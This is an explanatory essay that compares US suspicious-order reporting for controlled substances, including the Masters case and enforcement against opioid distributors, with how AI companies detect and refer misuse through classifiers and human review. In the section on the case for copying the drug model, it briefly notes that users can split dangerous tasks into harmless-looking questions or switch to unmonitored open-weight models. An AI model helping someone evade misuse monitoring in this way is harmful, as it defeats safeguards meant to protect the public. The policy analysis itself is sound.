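# What suspicious order reporting for controlled substances teaches AI misuse detection

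## Drug orders, AI requests and the case for comparing them

United States law requires companies that sell controlled substances to report suspicious orders. Controlled substances are drugs that the government restricts because people may abuse them or become dependent on them. A wholesaler must notify the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that enforces the drug laws, if an order suggests that medicines are reaching the black market, for example because of its unusual size or frequency. Sellers of certain chemicals that criminals can turn into drugs or explosives have similar duties.

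Companies that run AI models have a similar problem. They receive a very large number of ordinary requests, along with some from people who want help with a weapon, a cyberattack or a fraud. They have to decide which requests to refuse, which users to ban and whom to tell. Congress passed the main drug statute in 1970, so anyone writing a comparable duty for AI can first consult a long record.

### The closed system for drugs

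That statute, the Controlled Substances Act, aims both to get patients the drugs they need and to keep those drugs from anyone else, and these aims conflict. The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), a legal overview written for members of Congress, describes the classification of drugs as central to the Act. The Act sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules, based on their medical use and their potential for abuse and dependence. Schedule I holds drugs with no accepted medical use in the United States, such as heroin and LSD, which are legal only in federally approved research. Schedule II holds drugs that have a similar potential for abuse but that doctors do prescribe, including oxycodone, morphine, fentanyl and amphetamine. The controls loosen from Schedule II to Schedule V.

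Most medicines are not on any schedule. DEA estimated in 2010 that 10 to 11% of American prescriptions were for controlled substances. A new drug is generally not controlled until Congress or DEA lists it, though the Act also covers unlisted drugs that closely resemble those in Schedules I and II.

Anyone who makes, distributes or dispenses a controlled substance must register with DEA, unless an exemption applies, and may do only what the registration covers. Manufacturers and distributors (the wholesalers that buy medicines from manufacturers and sell them to pharmacies and hospitals) register every year. Pharmacies, hospitals and doctors register every one to three years. A distributor needs a separate registration for each warehouse. DEA can reject an applicant on public-interest grounds and can later revoke a registration, which ends that business's lawful trade in these drugs.

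Officials call the result a "closed system". Controlled substances pass lawfully from one registrant to the next, and an identifiable business or practitioner has to account for them at every step until they reach a patient or are destroyed. A buyer of Schedule I or II drugs has to place a written order, and a copy goes to DEA. Registrants take a full inventory every two years, and distributors have to keep their Schedule I and II stock in a safe, a vault or a steel cabinet built to specification. Patients don't have to register, because DEA considers a drug to have left the system once a patient has it.

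DEA also limits the supply of Schedule I and II substances. Every year it sets a national production quota for each one, and individual quotas for manufacturers, to prevent surpluses, which are more likely to be diverted to illegal use. DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) sets the quota at 50,237,652 grams, or about 50 tonnes, for oxycodone for sale and 150 grams for heroin. The agency's earlier proposal in the Federal Register (2025) lists the seven factors it considers, including past sales, stocks, expected demand, information from health agencies and the extent of any diversion. For example, medical use of seven common opioids fell by an average of 10.56% between 2023 and 2024, and DEA proposed a lower quota for each. DEA can also change quotas during the year. On November 10, 2026, when it published its proposed quotas for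 2027, it adjusted the 2026 quotas for hydromorphone, an opioid, and for several stimulants.

A quota limits how much of a drug manufacturers may produce, but it doesn't determine which pharmacies get it, which is decided further down the supply chain. DEA made this point when commenters on the 2026 quotas complained about the limits distributors set on pharmacy orders. Usually, a manufacturer makes the tablets, a distributor buys and stores them, a pharmacy orders them from the distributor, and a pharmacist gives them to a patient with a prescription.

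Diversion is the movement of legally made drugs or chemicals into illegal use, and it can happen at any of these points. *Drug Control* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, gives two examples. A "doctor shopper" poses as a genuine patient and visits several doctors to collect prescriptions, and criminal groups rob distributors and pharmacies. Drugs may also be diverted through a pharmacy that orders far more than its honest customers could use, which is the kind of diversion that suspicious order reporting is meant to catch.

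DEA tracks controlled substances with a database called the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System, or ARCOS, in which manufacturers and distributors record their transactions. It covers all drugs in Schedules I and II, narcotics in Schedule III and a few other drugs, according to DEA's *Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS)*. Federal and state investigators use it to find diversion and strengthen criminal cases. GAO reported that about 1,250 companies entered more than 72 million transactions a year, or nearly 200,000 a day.

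ARCOS records completed transactions. Companies may file quarterly, and although DEA asked them in 2024 and again in 2025 to file monthly, doing so is voluntary. A sale can therefore be weeks or months old before it appears. ARCOS also tracks drugs only as far as the pharmacy or hospital. States record what pharmacists dispense to patients in separate databases, each with its own rules on who may see the data. Unlike an ARCOS entry, a suspicious order report records the distributor's judgment that something looks wrong, and the distributor sends it on discovering the order.

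### How an AI company watches its service

An AI company's first safeguard is the model itself. Companies train chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the model should decline to give instructions, tactics or plans for violence, but should still discuss violence for historical, educational or preventive reasons, while leaving out operational detail.

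The company runs other programs alongside the model. The most important here is the misuse classifier, which scores requests or answers for signs of dangerous use. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude with special instructions or extra training. Several can run at once while the conversation continues, each looking for one type of harm. If a classifier detects an apparent attempt to write malware, for example, the system can give the main model extra instructions to steer its reply. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply altogether. These classifiers must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

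After automated systems flag a conversation at OpenAI, trained reviewers examine it along with its context and the user's behavior over time. They may dismiss the case as harmless, find a policy violation, or refer it for closer investigation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI disables the account, bans the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Anthropic issues warnings and, in severe cases, closes accounts.

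The last step is a referral, in which the company reports a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and it made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

An AI company is roughly like a drug distributor, its user like a pharmacy, and a referral like a suspicious order report. But distributors must follow a federal statute, while the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic describe enforcing are their own usage policies, which they can rewrite. Copying the drug model would mean creating a legal duty to detect and report misuse, which is now mostly governed by company policy.

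### False positives, base rates and precision

Both kinds of monitoring depend on flags, which are automatic marks on an order or request that call for a further decision. A flag can come from a simple rule, such as a threshold that marks every order above a certain quantity or every request above a certain score. GAO also describes two subtler methods. One looks for pharmacies that stand out from others in the same area, and the other looks for buyers who resemble known offenders. Three terms are needed to judge how well any method works.

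A false positive, or false alarm, is a flag on a legitimate order or request. For example, a distributor's software might flag a morphine order that a pharmacy doubled because a hospice opened nearby, or a misuse detector might flag a toxicology student's question to an AI model about how a nerve agent affects the body.

People can disagree about how common false positives are. When DEA sets opioid quotas, it estimates diversion by looking for warning signs in prescription records, including visits to many doctors and payment in cash. Members of the public objected that honest patients show the same signs when their doctor retires or they lose their health insurance. DEA replied that, in its experience, such cases would be too few to affect the estimate much.

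The base rate is the share of all orders or requests that are dangerous, whether or not anyone flags them. It depends on the customers, not the software, and nobody can measure it directly because successful diversion does not appear in the records as diversion.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are dangerous. It is easy to confuse with the share of dangerous items that the system flags, but the two can differ widely. Software that flagged every order would catch all diversion, but its precision would only equal the base rate. Precision depends on the base rate as well as the quality of the detector. When danger is rare, honest customers vastly outnumber dishonest ones, so wrongly flagging even a small fraction of the honest ones can produce more false flags than there are real cases.

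### The argument for copying the drug model

The case for a similar duty on AI companies depends on five premises, all of which must hold. A report is of little use if the suspicion behind it is baseless, if nobody reads it, or if the buyer has already gone elsewhere. The following sections test each premise against the evidence from drugs, chemicals and AI.

1. Sellers see signs of misuse that the state cannot. A distributor has the order in hand before the drugs leave the warehouse, while DEA may wait months for the ARCOS entry. The distributor also knows what else the pharmacy buys from it, including ordinary medicines that ARCOS does not cover. An AI company, similarly, holds the text of a conversation that no police officer has seen.

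2. Dangerous requests differ visibly from ordinary ones. Reporting presupposes that there is something to notice. In the drug trade this might be a small-town pharmacy that orders like a large hospital. The AI counterpart would be wording, subject matter or a course of questioning that sets a would-be attacker apart from a student, a novelist or a security engineer.

3. The false alarms are affordable. Every flag costs somebody something. The seller has to pay for an inquiry, and a legitimate customer may face delay or refusal, which for a pharmacy can mean a patient who goes without painkillers. On the AI side the costs include useful answers withheld and private conversations opened to a reviewer. The premise is that these costs stay below the harm that the flags prevent.

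4. Someone acts on the reports. A report prevents nothing by sitting in a file. DEA can inspect a pharmacy, investigate it and revoke its registration, so there is at least an agency with the power to follow up. For AI the premise requires a recipient with enough staff and technical knowledge to tell a serious referral from a weak one, and with the authority to do something about it.

5. Buyers cannot escape by splitting requests or going elsewhere. If a pharmacy can spread a large order over several distributors, each of them may see only a modest one. An AI user can break a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions, and OpenAI acknowledges that a single message may seem innocent when the wider pattern does not. The user can also open an account with another company, or turn to an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run without the maker watching. The closed system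 at least confines a pharmacy to suppliers that have registered with DEA. The argument needs something that would hold AI users in a comparable way.

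## What counts as a suspicious order, and what a distributor must do about it

Distributors have had to report suspicious orders since 1971, when the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs, DEA's predecessor, included the duty in the first regulations under the Controlled Substances Act. The rule is now section 1301.74(b) of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A distributor must "design and operate a system" that brings suspicious orders to its attention, and must inform DEA when it discovers one. The regulation gives three examples: orders of unusual size, orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern, and orders of unusual frequency.

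The regulation gives no numbers and no standard of comparison, so each distributor has to choose its own. An order for 5,000 oxycodone tablets might be unusual for the pharmacy that placed it, unusual for the size of the town, or ordinary.

Congress put the duty into statute in October 2018 in the SUPPORT Act, an opioid law. Registrants that distribute controlled substances must run a system to identify suspicious orders, ensure that the system complies with federal and state privacy law, and notify DEA when they discover a suspicious order or series of orders. The statutory definition repeats the examples from 1971 but introduces them with the words "may include, but is not limited to". According to DEA's account in the Federal Register (2020), some distributors had treated the 1971 list as complete and looked only at size, pattern and frequency.

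Congress did not add a threshold either. In a letter signed in December 2025, DEA (2026) confirmed to the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy that neither the Act nor the regulations limit how much a registrant may order, and that neither requires distributors to set their own limits. Many distributors set them anyway, and a 2022 settlement of opioid lawsuits requires the three largest to do so. The association had asked about buprenorphine, a controlled substance used to treat opioid addiction. In 2023 DEA and the health department had urged distributors to review their thresholds so that patients could get buprenorphine without undue delay.

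DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* (2023) gives the same answer about thresholds and says that the guidance has no legal force. A commentary on LexBlog objected that DEA had only repeated what it had told the industry for nearly twenty years, and that it owed distributors binding rules on the basics. The complaint seems fair, because a distributor can lose its registration over a judgment that DEA declines to define in advance.

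### Reporting, refusing and investigating

The DEA identifies five related obligations concerning suspicious orders, including the general one to maintain effective controls against diversion. Three of them apply to particular orders, which the distributor may have to report, refuse to ship, or investigate. People often confuse these three because one unusual order can require all of them, but each applies under different conditions.

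Reporting has the lowest threshold, since a suspicion is enough. The leading case is *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Pillard, writing for the court, called the distributor's reporting duty "a relatively modest one". The distributor only has to send DEA basic information, which investigators can combine with reports from elsewhere in the supply chain. It doesn't have to prove anything about its customer.

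DEA derived the duty to refuse from the general obligation to maintain effective controls, not from section 1301.74(b), which does not mention shipping. The D.C. Circuit traces the duty to DEA's 2007 decision against Southwood Pharmaceuticals, which sold the opioid hydrocodone to internet pharmacies. At first, Southwood checked only that its customers had a license and a DEA registration. DEA officials then warned the company that these customers were probably breaking the law, but it kept selling to all of them while it looked into their business. DEA found that millions of doses had probably reached the black market as a result, and it revoked Southwood's registration.

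Under Southwood, a distributor that has reported a suspicious order must either decline to ship it or investigate and satisfy itself that diversion is unlikely. DEA had already warned the industry of this in a September 2006 letter. In a second letter, in December 2007, DEA added that reporting an order does not excuse a distributor for filling it if the distributor knew, or should have known, that the drugs were being diverted.

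A distributor that reports a suspicious order and refuses to ship it doesn't have to investigate, Pillard wrote. If it wants to ship the order, it has to investigate first. An investigation can also remove the need for a report, because an order is no longer suspicious once the distributor has found an innocent explanation for everything odd about it.

Because these triggers differ, a distributor may report some orders and still ship them. Suppose a pharmacy's order doubles, and the distributor's inquiries show that the extra tablets almost certainly go to a new nursing home, but one detail remains unexplained. DEA's position in the Masters case was that any remaining basis for suspicion calls for a report. Since diversion is unlikely, the distributor may also ship the order.

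The timing of a report also matters. Some distributors sent DEA a list of "excessive purchases" at the end of the month, after they had filled the orders. Others sent the names of their largest buyers or of customers they had already dropped, or argued that their ARCOS entries were sufficient. Others reported an order and then shipped it without any inquiry. Some hardly reported at all. DEA's *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Decision and Order* (2023) describes the agency's charge that a distributor shipped almost 12,000 unusually large opioid orders in just over four years and filed three reports.

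### The Masters case

Masters supplied medicines in bulk to pharmacies across the United States. In October 2008 DEA accused it of filling suspicious hydrocodone orders from rogue internet pharmacies without telling the agency. The company settled in April 2009, paying $500,000 and promising to build a system to detect and report suspicious orders.

The system combined a computer program with a written protocol for staff. For each controlled drug, the program added up the doses a customer had ordered in each of the previous six calendar months. The highest monthly total became the customer's limit. If the customer's orders in any 30-day period went over the limit, the program held the most recent order for review. It also held an order if the customer had ordered more often in 30 days than in any of those six months, or if the timing was unusual for that customer.

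A hypothetical pharmacy orders 4,000, 4,200, 3,900, 5,000, 4,600 and 4,800 oxycodone tablets in six successive months. Its limit is 5,000, the highest of the six totals. In the seventh month it orders 4,500 tablets and later another 800. The month's total of 5,300 exceeds the limit, so the program holds the order for 800.

If staff ship the 800 tablets, the seventh month becomes the highest on record, and the limit rises to 5,300 tablets for the eighth month. If the pharmacy then orders 5,600 and staff ship those too, the limit rises again. A pharmacy that increased its orders by 6% a month would double them in a year, and the excess over the limit would look small each month. The rule also compares a pharmacy only with its own past orders from Masters, so one that had bought suspicious quantities at a steady rate for six months would have a high limit and cause no holds.

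The protocol required staff to call the pharmacy, ask for an explanation, write it down and verify it independently. They also had to obtain a utilization report, which lists everything the pharmacy dispensed in the latest month, and review the customer's file. The file might include notes from site visits, where an inspector would look for long lines at odd hours or a parking lot full of out-of-state license plates. Staff could ship the order if everything was consistent with a legitimate business. Otherwise they had to report the order and refuse it.

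DEA inspected the system in August 2009, when the new policies were days old. An investigator told Masters that the policies could work "if properly implemented". In 2013 DEA charged that the company had ignored them and had filled orders for millions of doses of oxycodone for eight illegitimate pharmacies in Florida and Nevada.

The files on the Florida pharmacies confirmed this. Employees deleted some held orders and reduced others until they no longer triggered a hold. In the example above, cutting the order from 800 tablets to 500 would bring the total to exactly 5,000 and keep the next month's limit from rising. Pillard accepted that deleting and reducing orders may have limited the flow of oxycodone. But DEA would never learn that the pharmacy had tried to buy more, and the court regarded such attempts as powerful evidence of illegal business.

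Employees released other orders in full, often with no record of a call to the pharmacy. Masters had told DEA that it kept permanent documentation on every held order, so DEA's Acting Administrator, who decided the case for the agency, inferred from the missing records that nobody had made the calls.

When Masters' staff did ask a pharmacy for an explanation, they tended to accept it. City View Pharmacy said it served two small nursing homes and was near a medical center. Masters had no record of the homes' names or how many people lived in them. Superior Pharmacy said it supplied a residential facility for juveniles, and nobody asked what the facility treated or whether its patients would need high-strength oxycodone. Medical Plaza Pharmacy cited the 60 doctors in its building, and nobody asked about their specialties.

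Some of the recorded reasons could not have been true. Employees cleared orders as within the customer's limit when the program had held those orders for exceeding it. They approved others as consistent with the customer's utilization report when the file had no current report. They also filled many orders "with reservation", a phrase the court took as a sign of doubt, without sharing their doubts with DEA.

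#### "Suspicious" or "likely diverted"

Masters disputed these findings in court, and its chief compliance officer had testified that staff investigated every held order. The court found ample evidence for DEA's account. It was harder to decide what the facts showed, and two DEA officials reached very different conclusions.

Administrative Law Judge Gail Randall thought that Masters had to report a held order only if its staff concluded that the pharmacy was "likely diverting" drugs. By that standard she found only one missed report, which she thought did not justify revoking the company's registration. The Acting Administrator rejected her standard. In his view, a distributor can have grounds to suspect an order on much weaker evidence than it would need to call diversion likely. He quoted *Black's Law Dictionary*, which defines suspicion as something that can rest on slight or inconclusive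 evidence. By his standard Masters had failed to report hundreds of suspicious orders, and he revoked its registration.

Masters argued before the D.C. Circuit that it had designed the program to be over-inclusive. The computer held every order that might be suspicious, along with many that weren't, and an order counted as suspicious only after an employee had investigated it and decided that it was. This is a sensible way to build a detector, because a broad automated screen runs first and people review only the orders it holds.

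The court disagreed, mostly because the program screened for the same features that the regulation lists. The program held orders that were larger, more frequent or differently timed than any in the previous six months, and the regulation lists unusual size, frequency and pattern. Pillard wrote that such orders are unusual "as a matter of common sense and ordinary language". A held order therefore counted as suspicious until staff dispelled the suspicion. She added that Masters would have lost even under its own theory. If no order was suspicious until an employee had completed the protocol, and employees routinely failed to complete it, then the company had no working system for identifying suspicious orders.

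The ruling does not make every flag a suspicion. A flag is a suspicion only if it gives a reason to think that something may be wrong with the order. Masters' flags did, because its program looked for the departures from normal that the regulation lists. If a distributor held one order in a hundred at random as a quality check, those flags would not need a report, because random selection gives no reason to suspect an order.

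The court also gave DEA considerable deference. It asked whether substantial evidence supported the agency's findings and whether the agency's reading of its own regulation was reasonable, which is an easier test to meet than whether that reading was the best one. Because the court decided the case on the reporting duty alone, it described the duty to refuse but did not need to rule on how far that duty goes.

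The ruling has a slightly perverse effect. A sensitive program holds more orders than a lax one, and the distributor must report or clear each held order, any of which can become evidence against it. A distributor with a lax program may be violating its duty to design a proper system, but an investigator can count neglected flags in a file far more easily than flags that a better program would have raised.

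#### Signs other than size

Masters also argued that DEA could call an order suspicious only for its size, pattern or frequency. The agency had relied on several other signs, nearly all of them about the pharmacy rather than the order.

- An ordinary retail pharmacy sells a mixture of controlled and other medicines. At Tru-Valu Drugs, controlled substances made up 60 to 80% of medicine sales.
- Buyers with illegitimate prescriptions prefer cash, because card and insurance payments leave a trail. Customers of The Drug Shoppe paid cash for 85% of their controlled-substance prescriptions.
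- Medical Plaza bought oxycodone from Masters for $39, while insurers reimbursed $32. A pharmacy that loses money on every insured sale may have other buyers who pay more.
- Englewood Specialty Pharmacy told Masters that 30% of its prescriptions were for controlled substances. Its utilization report showed nearly 70%.

The court sided with DEA. In the regulation, suspicious orders "include" the listed kinds, and that word usually introduces examples. The Acting Administrator had pointed out that under the narrower reading, a distributor that knew a customer was diverting drugs would have no duty to report if the customer ordered normal amounts at normal intervals. Congress adopted the broader reading in the SUPPORT Act the following year.

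### The report database and the unfinished rule

For decades, distributors sent reports to DEA's field offices in no fixed format, often without explaining why an order was suspicious. The SUPPORT Act required a central database within a year, and DEA opened it on October 23, 2019, one day before the deadline. According to DEA's *Suspicious Orders Report System (SORS)*, the database is for registrants that distribute controlled substances to other registrants, and filing a report there satisfies the duty to notify the agency. Companies that already report to ARCOS use the same login. A 2024 DEA conference presentation lists SORS, ARCOS and a register of thefts and losses among the data sources for the agency's diversion staff.

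In November 2020 DEA proposed to rewrite the regulation as well. The proposal introduces an intermediate category, the "order received under suspicious circumstances", which covers anything that a distributor's system has flagged, held or blocked, along with other signs of possible diversion. A distributor that receives one would have two options:

1. It can report the order to the database at once, decline to ship it, and keep a record.
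2. It can investigate before shipping. If it dispels every suspicious circumstance within seven calendar days of receiving the order, it may ship without a report, but must keep a record of how it reached that conclusion. If any suspicion remains after seven days, it must report the order and refuse it.

This partly restores the distinction that Masters had argued for. A flagged order would not immediately count as suspicious, and the distributor would have a week to investigate it. But distributors could no longer leave flags unanswered, because any order still unresolved after that week would become a suspicious order. The distributor would also have to record what looked wrong, what steps it took, what it learned and what resolved each doubt, a requirement aimed at files like the one on City View.

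Under either option, the proposal would also require a distributor to refuse every order it reports. At present, a distributor with a slight remaining doubt about an order can report it and still ship it if diversion is unlikely. Under the proposal, a pharmacy with an honest but incomplete explanation would go without its tablets, and its patients might too.

DEA does not appear to have finished the rule. Its December 2025 letter relied on the statute and the existing regulations. The list of rules and notices that DEA (2026) published between July and December 4, 2026 contains neither a final rule on suspicious orders nor a withdrawal of the proposal. It contains a 60-day notice on suspicious orders, dated July 29, 2026, but agencies use such notices to invite comment on the information they collect, and the notices do not change regulations.

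The figures behind the proposal give an idea of the workload. Before SORS, DEA ran a smaller central database for companies that had agreed to use it, usually after an enforcement case. It received 447,140 reports in 2014 and 102,434 in 2018. DEA attributes the fall to fewer companies being bound by such agreements, so we can infer little from it about how much suspicious ordering there was.

DEA forecast 338,840 flagged orders a year. DEA's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, which estimates the burden on industry, divides these into 67,768 suspicious orders, at 20 minutes each, and 271,072 orders received under suspicious circumstances, at 15 minutes each. The total is about 90,000 hours and $4.7 million a year across about 100 companies. The split is exactly one fifth to four fifths, so it looks like an assumption rather than a count. If the larger group stands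 for orders that distributors investigate and clear, DEA expected most flagged orders to be legitimate. Fifteen minutes seems short for the inquiry that the Masters protocol called for, and probably covers little more than the paperwork.

### Judging a prompt instead of an order

A distributor learns almost nothing from the product itself, because a bottle of oxycodone bound for a cancer ward is identical to one bound for the black market. The evidence has to come from the amount, the timing and the customer, so the regulation focuses on departures from normal.

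An AI request usually has none of these features. A prompt has no quantity, and a new user has no history. An established user's history may not help either, since the same person can ask about a tax form, a poem and a computer virus in one afternoon. But the content of a prompt can reveal more than a bottle of tablets does. A request for working instructions to make a nerve agent is alarming the first time anyone sends it. Misuse classifiers such as Anthropic's assess requests mainly by their content.

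Judging requests by their content avoids two weaknesses of the Masters program. First, the judgment doesn't depend on a user's history, so a classifier can catch a dangerous request from a first-time user or from someone who has always asked dangerous questions. Second, answering one request doesn't automatically raise the limit for the next. The classifier could still become more permissive over time, though, if the company trains it on past decisions and reviewers have been clearing requests too easily.

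Some measures of deviation do have AI counterparts. A company can notice a sudden burst of requests, a group of linked accounts, or a user who rewords the same question after each refusal. OpenAI's reviewers already consider a user's behavior over time. The Masters court also accepted signs other than order size, and these would be a useful model because they concern the customer as a whole. But each sign relied on knowing what is normal for honest pharmacies, such as the usual share of controlled drugs in their sales. An AI company would need to know what honest toxicologists or security engineers ask, and how often.

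The difference is clearest when somebody tries to dispel a suspicion. Suppose a pharmacy's monthly order jumps from 5,000 tablets to 9,000 because a hospital has opened next door, and the distributor's program holds the order. A compliance officer can confirm that the hospital exists, ask how many beds it has and whether it performs surgery, and check whether the pharmacy's sales of ordinary medicines have also gone up. The officer can then estimate how many tablets are needed and compare that number with the order. If the hospital accounts for about 4,000 tablets a month, it explains the increase and the order is no longer suspicious.

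Suppose a virology student opens an account with an AI company and asks which features of a flu virus affect how easily it spreads between mammals. A classifier flags the question because the subject overlaps with work on making viruses more dangerous. When asked for a reason, the student mentions a seminar. This is about as weak as City View's explanation about its two nursing homes, because it is plausible but the company can't check it within the conversation. If the company answered the question because of that explanation, it would be doing what Masters' staff did.

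Checking the student's story would also help less than checking the pharmacy's. Proof of enrollment would explain the student's curiosity, but a real student can still have bad intentions and could use the same answer for a seminar or for something worse. The company can't limit its answer to what the seminar requires the way a distributor can limit a shipment to what the hospital needs. It can only decide how much detail is safe to give someone who is probably, but not certainly, harmless.

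The drug reporting duty applies to sales between registered businesses. DEA explained in the Federal Register that a pharmacy has to report a suspicious order when it distributes drugs to another registrant, but not a patient who presents a suspicious prescription. The pharmacist has a separate responsibility not to fill an illegitimate prescription. Many users of AI chatbots are private individuals, so in this respect they are more like patients than pharmacies. A law that required AI companies to report these users' suspicious requests would go further than the drug rule.

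Suppose a legislator applied the Masters ruling directly to AI and treated every classifier flag as a suspicion that the company had to investigate or report. DEA's forecast works out at about nine flagged orders per company per day. A hypothetical AI service with 100 million conversations a day, whose classifiers flagged one in a thousand, would have 100,000 flags a day. Within four days, it would have more flags than DEA forecasts for the whole drug industry in a year. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 25,000 hours a day, which would require more than 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. The reviewers would also read many private conversations, most of them probably harmless.

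The seven-day period would not work either, because a chatbot's user expects a reply within seconds, while a pharmacy can usually wait a few days for a delivery. In practice the company would have to choose the other option and refuse at once. A distributor that refuses an order gives up a sale and may lose a customer, which gives it some reason not to refuse too readily. An AI company loses very little by refusing one more prompt, so it would have good reason to refuse and report every prompt its classifiers flagged, including the virology student's. Or it could make the classifiers less sensitive so that it had fewer flags to answer for.

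A workable duty would have to distinguish a flag from a suspicion, as DEA's 2020 proposal does. Most classifier flags could lead to an automatic response, such as extra instructions to the model or a more guarded answer, with no legal consequence. The duty to investigate could begin at a narrower point, such as when a user keeps pressing for operational details of a weapon after a refusal. Somebody would have to define that point in advance, and DEA has not managed to do the equivalent for tablets, even though it can count them.

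## How the duty was enforced against opioid distributors

The reporting duty was more than thirty years old when DEA began to enforce it against the largest distributors. Agency officials told GAO that they began focusing on opioid wholesalers in about 2005. Three of those wholesalers, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (which renamed itself Cencora in 2023), supply about 90% of the opioids distributed in the United States.

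The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) describes the sanctions available to DEA. For minor faults, DEA sends a letter of admonition. For serious ones, it can sign a memorandum of agreement, a contract in which the company promises to improve, or issue an order to show cause, which starts the process of revoking the company's registration. If DEA finds an imminent danger to the public, it can issue an immediate suspension order, which stops the company's trade in controlled substances. Federal prosecutors can also seek civil penalties or bring criminal charges.

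### The first suspensions and the repeat cases

In April 2007 DEA suspended the registration of AmerisourceBergen's warehouse in Orlando, Florida, which it accused of supplying hydrocodone to rogue internet pharmacies. The company settled within two months. It paid no penalty, promised a better monitoring program and regained its registration that summer. Late in 2007 DEA suspended the registrations of three Cardinal warehouses, in Florida, New Jersey and Washington state. Cardinal paid $34 million in October 2008 to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious hydrocodone orders. McKesson had settled similar claims for $13.25 million in May 2008. Both companies promised to find and report such orders in future.

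In February 2012 DEA suspended Cardinal's warehouse in Lakeland, Florida, one of the three it had suspended in 2007, this time over sales of oxycodone to four pharmacies. Cardinal challenged the order in court and lost, then accepted a two-year suspension of the warehouse. In December 2016 it paid another $44 million to settle claims in Florida, Maryland and New York.

The pharmacy chain Walgreens distributed drugs to its own stores. In September 2012 DEA suspended its warehouse in Jupiter, Florida, and in June 2013 the company agreed to pay $80 million. The government said the warehouse had failed to report suspicious orders and Walgreens pharmacies had filled prescriptions they should have known were illegitimate. A distributor that supplies its own stores can see what they dispense, so Walgreens had better information than a wholesaler would, but it also had to report suspicious orders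 from its own stores. In 2025 it agreed to pay up to $350 million more to settle federal claims about invalid prescriptions, although those claims concerned its pharmacies, not its warehouses.

McKesson's second case ended in January 2017 with a $150 million penalty and the staged suspension of its registrations at warehouses in Colorado, Florida, Michigan and Ohio. According to the Justice Department, the Colorado warehouse processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled substances from 2008, the year of McKesson's first settlement, to 2013. It reported 16 as suspicious, all connected to one customer that McKesson had recently dropped. *The Washington Post* and *60 Minutes* later reported that DEA investigators had wanted a fine of more than $1 billion.

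The penalty was less than a tenth of one percent of McKesson's annual sales of almost $200 billion. Distributors keep only a small part of their sales as profit, so this comparison makes the penalty look lighter than it was. But McKesson could still settle without a trial, even though it had already paid $13.25 million and then broken the same promise for years. Settlements also left the law unclear, because no court had to decide exactly what the duty required of a large distributor. The leading decision involved Masters, a much smaller distributor that chose to fight its case.

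### A prosecution and a revocation

In April 2019, federal prosecutors brought the first criminal charges against a distributor and its executives over opioid sales. The company was Rochester Drug Cooperative, a wholesaler in New York State. It filled more than 1.5 million orders for controlled substances between 2012 and 2016 and reported four as suspicious. Over the same period, its annual oxycodone sales rose from 4.7 million tablets to 42.2 million, and the pay of its chief executive, Laurence Doud, more than doubled.

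The company admitted its conduct and agreed to pay $20 million, and in return prosecutors deferred the charges. It filed for bankruptcy the next year. Its former compliance chief pleaded guilty, and in 2022 a jury convicted Doud of conspiring to distribute drugs and to defraud the United States. In March 2023, about six years after the last of those sales, a judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison.

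The case of Morris & Dickson, the Louisiana distributor that filed three reports in just over four years, shows how slowly DEA's own procedure can work. DEA suspended the company in May 2018, but withdrew the order after a federal judge temporarily blocked it, and began ordinary revocation proceedings instead. An administrative law judge recommended revocation in 2019, but DEA's Administrator did not agree until May 2023, and the company kept shipping in the meantime. DEA blamed the delay partly on the pandemic and on the company's requests for more time.

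Even then, DEA gave Morris & Dickson 90 days before the revocation took effect, and the two sides used the time to negotiate. Under a settlement announced in February 2024, the company stayed in business but admitted wrongdoing, paid $19 million, gave up one of its registrations and accepted closer monitoring.

### West Virginia and the national settlement

Most of these cases concerned a few warehouses or pharmacies. The scale of the shipments became widely known in December 2016, when the reporter Eric Eyre published DEA figures in the *Charleston Gazette-Mail*. Distributors had sent 780 million hydrocodone and oxycodone pills to West Virginia between 2007 and 2012, or about 433 for every resident. In those years 1,728 people in the state died of overdoses involving the two drugs.

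A committee of the House of Representatives then opened an inquiry. At a hearing in May 2018, it asked the current or former heads of five distributors whether their companies had contributed to the opioid epidemic. Only the chairman of Miami-Luken, a small Ohio firm, said yes. In a report that December, the committee's staff described how distributors had sent 20.8 million opioid pills over roughly a decade to two pharmacies in Williamson, a town of about 3,000 people. The staff criticized the distributors for ignoring such volumes, and DEA for failing to use the shipment data it already held.

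By then thousands of cities, counties and states were suing the industry. In February 2022 McKesson, Cardinal and AmerisourceBergen completed a national settlement worth up to $21 billion over 18 years, most of which had to go to treatment, prevention and other responses to the epidemic. The drug maker Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $5 billion more. The distributors did not admit wrongdoing, but they accepted an outside monitor, a data clearinghouse that combines their shipment records, and rules that keep sales staff out of decisions on suspicious orders. The monitoring terms have also caused problems for patients.

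The sum is far larger than all the federal penalties combined, but the companies can pay it over many years. AmerisourceBergen's share is roughly $6.4 billion, or about $360 million a year. Claims Journal's *Judge Trims US Lawsuit Accusing Cencora of Fueling Opioid Epidemic* (2023) puts the company's annual revenue at $238.6 billion, so each year's payment equals about half a day's revenue.

Local governments in West Virginia stayed out of the national settlement, hoping to recover more (Carrier Management, 2025). Many of them reached a separate $400 million settlement with the three distributors in August 2022. The city of Huntington and surrounding Cabell County had already taken their claims to trial.

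### The Huntington and Cabell County case

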